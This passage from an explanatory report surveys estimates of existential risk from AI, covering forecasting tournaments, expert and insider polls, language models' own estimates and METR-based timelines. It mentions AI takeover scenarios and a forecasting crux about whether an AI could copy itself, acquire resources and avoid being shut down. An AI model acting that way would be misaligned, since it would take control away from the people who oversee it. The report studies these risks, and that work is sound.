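| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to act. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

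Experts also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. With rapid progress, the median for 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of each respondent's total, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with the other dangers that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. By that reasoning, some pandemics and wars count as AI catastrophes, though most of them would not involve a superintelligence with aims of its own.

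The 10% for rapid progress is close to the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence, because AI that surpasses the best humans at everything is at least near superintelligence. But the scenario only requires AI to match the best humans, and forecasters who fear AI far beyond human ability might give a higher figure for superintelligence. The scenario's early date probably raises the 10%, because people would have only a few years to prepare before 2030, whereas p(M given A) over a century also covers superintelligence that arrives in 2060 or 2090. Some of the 2% for slow progress may also come from superintelligence that arrives later, since slow progress to 2030 does not rule it out.

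The panel also forecast a different outcome. It would include a catastrophe that killed 11% of humanity, and might include one in which people used AI as a weapon, but it would exclude a takeover in which few people died. Extinction within five years is one kind of global catastrophe, so an expert who gives the catastrophe a 10% probability can give that kind of extinction at most 10%. The median in AI Impacts' latest survey was also 10%, but this is a coincidence, since that figure was for extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no assumption about the speed of progress. Combining the panel's slow and rapid cases into one probability would require a forecast of how likely each is.

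A later round, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that life expectancy in the United States would reach 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The 95-year forecast is compatible with a 10% chance of global catastrophe under the same rapid progress, because a one-in-ten disaster barely changes the median of the possible outcomes.

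### The 2022 tournament

Before LEAP, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Participants forecast the risk of catastrophe, defined as in LEAP, and of extinction, defined as a human population below 5,000. The expert figures in the AI column are the medians of those who specialised in AI.

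| Caused by AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Global catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' forecast of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives a chance of 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters that an AI catastrophe would leave almost nobody alive. This estimate is crude because it uses medians, and it is not p(E given M) because a catastrophe doesn't require a misaligned AI. It does suggest that the two groups disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would lead to extinction.

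The superforecasters and experts disagreed about more than the arrival of AGI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 when they assumed AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070. But four times their original estimate of 0.38% is only about 1.5%, half of what the experts gave without that assumption.

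The tournament's experts were an unusual group, so the difference between their 12% in 2022 and the panel's 2% and 10% in 2026 doesn't show that experts have become less worried. According to the full report, as quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that people willing to spend months debating existential risks were already more open to unusual beliefs. LEAP draws on a wider range of experts, including economists and people from industry.

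The organisers had hoped that the experts and superforecasters would converge. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the plan was for experts to contribute knowledge and superforecasters to contribute skill at prediction, with teams competing for cash prizes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

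Ideal reasoners who learn that a well-informed person disagrees with them would usually change their forecasts at least a little. Karger and colleagues find the participants' persistent disagreement less surprising if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome won't be known soon enough to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

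Participants who commented on the announcement had more mundane explanations. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. Better discussions might have changed people's estimates more, though Karger and colleagues' explanation would apply to those discussions too. According to the announcement, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of each estimate may therefore reflect a person's general sense of how dangerous the world is, which no argument about AI in particular would change.

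### Accuracy on the questions that have resolved

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI, superforecasters more severely. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

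Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it turned out to be, so neither was simply slow to believe in new technology. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

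The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held particular views about long-run risk. It found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. If the more accurate participants had mostly given low estimates, that would have been a reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38%. So far, the tournament's scores are little help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

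There is little evidence from other sources. A commenter on the tournament's announcement said that some of the strongest performers in Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest, including the team Samotsvety, rated AI catastrophe as more likely than the average superforecaster did. The commenter acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that Alexander had picked out the names.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers who study forecasting disagree about how much weight to put on the missed AI forecasts. Some argue that progress on one AI benchmark goes with progress on others, so four misses may amount to a single mistake, which proves little. Others argue that the usually successful forecasting method works poorly for AI. Good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, but in AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such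 as the steady gains from building larger models, have done better. The article also describes a newer miss. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, meaning one of a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics.

These misses bear mainly on p(A). They are a reason to expect powerful AI earlier than the superforecasters did in 2022, and so to raise their estimate of catastrophe somewhat. They are much weaker evidence about whether such AI would be misaligned, because nobody has yet scored a forecast about that. Another test of the arrival forecasts comes in 2030, when the tournament will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

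### Pairing the concerned with the sceptical

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 participants for an adversarial collaboration, a smaller and more intensive format in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

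The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left a large population and a working economy would not count. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about the chance of extinction or collapse, and people worried about disempowerment might have given higher figures under a broader definition.

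Participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One crux was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

On average, such a question narrows the gap between the two sides' estimates only if they expect different answers. Each person's current estimate is already an average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think that answer is.

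| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 20% | 22% | 17% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.12% | 0.4% | 0.05% |

The gap today is 19.9 percentage points. It would grow to 21.6 after a "yes" and shrink to about 17 after a "no". If the real chance of "yes" is 40%, halfway between the two opinions, the expected gap after the answer is known is 0.4 × 21.6 + 0.6 × 16.95 = 18.8 points, about one point smaller than today.

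The real result was about the same size. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, resolving a leading crux would close about 5% of the gap in expectation, or roughly 1 point out of 20. Several cruxes together might close more, but the participants had looked for the evidence most likely to settle their disagreement before 2030, and what they found would leave nearly all of it unresolved.

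The two groups were much closer on a broader question that covered a longer period. Asked whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently think AI could go very badly but doubt that it will destroy humanity by 2100.

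### Scoring forecasts about the end of the century

The evidence that superforecasters are unusually good comes from questions about the near future. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The year 2100 is about ninety times as far away as 300 days. Alexander mentions one study of forecasts over twenty-five years as the only encouraging result in the research on longer periods.

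AI may eventually make it possible to test longer-range forecasts. AI forecasters took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, and the institute's analysis in July suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on ordinary questions. Researchers could in principle remove everything an AI knows about recent decades and ask it to forecast them, which would avoid a long wait for results, but nobody has shown that this works. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, just as people have.

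Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even over short periods. If no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and one who said 10% gets 0.01. Both scores are excellent, and the difference could easily be luck. A forecast about this century can be tested only once. Thirty independent trials without a catastrophe would separate the two forecasters better, because the chance of that result is about 55% if the true risk is 2% per trial and about 4% if it is 10%.

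Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. A commenter on the tournament's announcement cited a survey in which members of the public put the chance of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An institute staff member replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, since many experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The commenter agreed but said that even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter a great deal. AI Impacts' surveys have the same weakness because they asked for percentages.

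Rewards normally give forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but nobody can collect a prize or pay a penalty after human extinction. A forecaster who cared only about money would answer 0%, because that answer earns the most in every future where people survive.

Nobody could collect on a bet after human extinction, so the sceptic would have to pay first. A sceptic could give a worried forecaster $100 now, to be repaid with interest in 2100 if humanity survives. At 2% a year above inflation, $100 grows to about $430 over 74 years. A forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance could promise about $480, because there would be a 10% chance of never having to repay it. But raising the interest rate from 2% to about 2.14% would increase the repayment by the same amount. The terms of the bet would therefore depend more on people's guesses about future interest rates than on their views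 about extinction, and both parties would probably die before it was settled.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute instead paid bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, both of which it could judge immediately. The participants who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. People who are good at predicting others may also be good at judging risk, but it is equally possible that these participants held views near the middle of the group and could predict others by assuming they thought the same way. In that case, the bonus would pay people to agree with the majority whether or not it is right.

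## Estimates by AI safety specialists and company insiders

AI safety specialists tend to give higher probabilities than AI researchers in general or forecasting panels. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

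The 25% covers more than a superintelligence that kills everyone. The question wasn't limited to AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count too. Attendees also read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future in which people deliberately hand over control to a successor species that keeps many of their values.

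The median attendee gave a 50% chance that AGI would exist by 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, better and more cheaply than people. Several attendees said they would have named an earlier year for desk jobs alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for desk work, though its forecast was for AI that could outperform the top tenth of professionals.

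### Earlier polls of specialists

Attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave a median estimate of 5% for the probability that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. None of the later polls asked a question that covers so nearly every step from the arrival of superintelligent AI to human extinction. In 2021 a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations. Another team had asked a broader group a similar question in 2020.

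| Answers from | Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse than it could have been because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The 2020 survey's answers were much lower than the 2021 survey's, although only the 2020 survey counted deliberate misuse, which should have made its answers higher. This is partly because different people replied. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in 2021, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. In 2021, MIRI staff averaged 80%, while respondents who named other employers averaged 28%, not far from the 2020 mean of 23%.

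Even without MIRI, the medians remain far apart, at 26% and 10%. The question format may explain some of the gap. In 2020 respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. In 2021 they could give any number. Because the questions and respondents differed so much, the rise from 5% in 2008 to 25% in 2026 can't be read as a trend.

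### Statements by named people

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express notes that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he rated the risk from present models as low. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he was concerned about superintelligence emerging when AI systems improve themselves.

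On the BBC's Newsnight, Victoria Derbyshire then asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he believed the same. He replied that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate" and confirmed this when she pressed him, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He also called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, but said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

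The nonprofit Palisade Research later recorded video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Czech site Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a risk he considers absurdly high.

Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, said in November that the chance of an AI takeover is about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes they will do better. He also gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according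 to the blogger thezvi (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

| Person | When and where | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | X, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton | BBC, 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Hinton | The Guardian, October 2026 | AI causes human extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% |
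| Irving | Palisade interview, autumn 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | About 50% |
| Nanda | Palisade interview, autumn 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Christiano | Hinton Lectures, November 2026 | AI takeover | If people build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Axios, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% |

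Only Hubinger's figure and Hinton's first one clearly describe the same event over the same period, and they aren't independent, because Derbyshire offered Hinton the 10%. Hinton had also given about 10% in 2023. His two answers don't fit together well. A 10% risk in each of the next three decades would total 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A total of 10–20% means either that most of the risk falls in the first decade or that he doesn't intend the figures to be precise enough for this calculation.

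Irving puts the probability of extinction at 50%. Christiano gives the same figure for an AI takeover, which some or most people might survive, and his estimate assumes that development goes ahead at full speed.

The chance of an AI takeover can be much higher than the chance of extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, slightly less than Hubinger's 10%. Greenblatt's 25% covers the 300 years after a takeover, so the chance of extinction within the decade would be lower.

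Hubinger's 10% estimate also depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive within the decade. Someone who shares that estimate, attributes all of the risk to superintelligence and gives it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade must think that, if it does arrive by then, it has at least a 20% chance of killing everyone before the decade ends.

Other estimates are much higher. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95% and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at over 80%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can control a superintelligence, also regards catastrophe as nearly certain. Yudkowsky's argument applies only if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so he and Hubinger give different figures partly because they are answering different questions.

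Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, is at the other extreme. The JLW Newsletter (2026) attributes to him a probability below 0.01% and the remark that an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of a strike in any given century is about one in a million. Taken literally, his comparison implies a probability at least a hundred times smaller than 0.01%.

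### Who joins, who speaks and who gets quoted

People who think AI might end humanity have a reason to work on preventing it. Suppose 1,000 people consider a career in AI safety. Of these, 900 put the risk at 2% and 100 put it at 40%, so the average is 5.8%. If 1% of the first group and half of the second join the field, it will have 59 members with an average estimate of 34%. Nobody in this invented example changes their mind, yet the size and mean match those of the summit poll.

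The calculation shows that a high average among specialists is weak evidence that studying the subject leads people to high estimates. It doesn't show which group is right, because the 100 worried people may have understood an argument that the other 900 missed.

The summit's organisers also chose whom to invite. A critic of the poll said they had selected people partly for already sharing a set of ideas, then gave them memos by prominent members of the same circle. The organisers agreed about the selection but thought the memos had little effect, since many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading them.

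Palisade acknowledges that its interviews aren't representative either. It approached people through its own contacts, and most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say. Safety teams are overrepresented, and Palisade had published only 12 of its 22 interviews when Smartmania reported on them.

Other pressures push stated estimates down. Coxon says that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to fear in private. One researcher recalled feeling odd about answering 65% in the 2020 survey when they expected respected colleagues to say 10%. Employees also have a financial interest in how the public sees their company, though it isn't clear whether this raises or lowers their estimates. Some people saw Hubinger's post as a calculated scare before Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, while others saw it as a blunder that could damage the sale. Mary Phuong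 of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

News coverage favours people who give numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. That warning couldn't appear in a list of p(doom) values because it didn't include a percentage. Such a list also leaves out the views of any researcher who considers the whole question silly and has never thought about a figure.

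The audience at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 was strongly self-selected. Soares summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections. Before and after the event, they asked the audience for the probability that AI advances will cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 of about 180 attendees.

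Before Soares spoke, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The talk and discussion raised the audience's mean by about 6 points, to 56.9%. Self-selection probably accounts for much of the initial 34-point gap, though the assumption that companies would be unimpeded and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed.

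The change depended on how much people already knew.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, and their confidence also rose most. The experts' decline comes from two people and could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard an argument for danger may feel pressure to give a higher figure. The experiment also had no comparison group that heard a lecture with the opposite message, which might have moved newcomers just as far the other way, so it can't show whether participants learned something or were only persuaded.

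### The same question for language models

In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10.0%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of AI researchers in 2023 answered between 0% and 70%. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

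This close agreement would be stronger evidence if the models' answers were independent. Averaging 241 independent estimates cancels out most of their individual errors, but averaging can't remove an error that all the estimates share. Language models are trained on overlapping collections of human writing, which may include the AI Impacts surveys and Hinton's interviews, and their developers then train them further to give acceptable answers. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. Treating the models' 10% as a separate estimate would therefore largely count the human estimates twice.

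Some differences between models are harder to explain as copying. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. More capable models might understand the danger better, but they might also reproduce the specialist literature more closely. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers exclude published figures from the training data.

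### Numbers that nobody can check

Critics object that none of these estimates can be disproved. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, argues in a CNN report carried by Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. In the same report, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning, calls appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and asks for a chain of physical evidence before governments legislate.

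Even a forecast with a deadline is hard to test. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If humanity survives to 2036, they should lower their confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to 47%, because survival was likely either way.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider what could justify a probability of extinction by AI when there are no past cases to count. Scientists who study asteroids can rely on physics and thousands of observed small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of extinction by AI, so estimates rest only on the forecaster's judgement.

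A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, except that one of them never goes below 1%. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. A forecaster could therefore overstate one-in-a-million risks by a factor of ten thousand without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers or companies using such forecasts, but they think a government that imposes costly restrictions owes the public a better justification.

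Stating a guess as a percentage can also make it seem more authoritative than it is. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says the speaker's reputation takes the place of data. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly complained that Hinton's number isn't scientific just because a scientist said it. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, Hinton answered that he wants to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a prediction, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. His answer supports the warning better than it supports his specific number, since 5% or 20% would have served the same purpose.

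Decisions about safety still require a number, even when people refuse to give one. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a $10 trillion loss pays for itself on average if the loss would otherwise have a probability above 0.02%. A government that rejects the measure because the danger is too remote is acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if no official writes down a figure.

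Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* adds that the alternative to giving probabilities is vaguer language. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and people might reasonably act differently on each. Giving a percentage also doesn't imply having much evidence. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities also make people accountable, because others can track who has been right about AI progress. But that record, like the scores from the 2022 tournament, would mostly test forecasts of superintelligent AI's arrival.

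Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that decisions do not need probabilities. He wants people to propose courses of action, criticise them as hard as they can and choose whichever survives best. Many committees work this way, and it keeps attention on reasons. But some of the criticism will concern likelihood. Anyone who opposes a ban on superintelligence because the danger is too remote to justify one has roughly estimated the probability of that danger, and others can reasonably ask how remote they think it is.

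## Estimates from trends and historical comparisons

Some researchers estimate parts of this risk without asking experts for a probability. They estimate when superintelligence will arrive by extending measured trends in AI ability, or by counting the years people have tried to build it without success. They estimate what it would do to humanity by looking at what happened to other species when a more capable one appeared. These methods still need judgement, but readers can see where it is used, change an assumption and redo the calculation.

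### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known trend comes from METR, which hires professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. METR then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the system's 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

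The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the AI's working time, since an AI typically finishes them several times faster than a person would. Results also vary a lot among tasks of similar length. METR tried GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

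In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6, 6.9 or 17 in a year, so forecasts depend heavily on the starting date. They also depend on the choice of tasks. With the new set, METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed.

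To find the point where an AI starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the AI fails, and by spring 2026 it was running out of them. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks are also expensive to time. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

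METR published new measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. A working year is about 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings. If the trend holds, AI will reach year-long tasks in about 20 months, in mid-2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take until 2030.

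An AI could complete a year's worth of well-specified programming and still be poor at deciding what to program, so neither date is a forecast of superintelligence. METR's November tests included some tasks that require this kind of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers improve models largely by rewarding them for success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when nobody will know for years whether a research direction was good.

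The main set of tasks leaves out other difficulties of ordinary work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others, rarely require the AI to economise on a scarce resource and rarely punish mistakes. He also objects that METR based its human completion times on a very small and biased sample of people.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, AI agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon for this work is therefore under four hours, compared with a working week in METR's estimate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that forecasts of imminent superintelligence greatly overestimate AI's real abilities. Naam finds that the gap is growing, because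 the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability lengthened far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply.

However, OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth in task length at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long, so the length they could manage at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. The comparison is rough because staff may have given the agents different work as they improved.

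Growth may still slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, attributes part of the recent speed to companies spending more of their computing power on reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards success. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share is sizeable and companies can no longer multiply it so quickly. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is longer than 89 days but still well below the earlier seven months.

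### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses such measurements to estimate dates for a series of milestones. One is an automated coder, which can do nearly all the programming in AI research. A superhuman AI researcher can also choose the experiments, so a company would rather rely on such AIs alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The next milestone is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence. The group's model allows for each advance to speed up the research that leads to the next.

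Its published dates have moved back and forth.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AI could plausibly surpass human cognitive performance by 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| February 2026 | AGI between 2029 and 2032 |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
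| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The delay to the 2030s came partly from a new model that accounted for slow data centre construction and shortages of electricity and chips, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. In February the group judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as it had expected, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

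The return to 2027 came mainly from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, that use of AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

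The 80% figure is a judgement that outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1.7-fold speed-up and other recent data to estimate, in several ways, when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

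| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
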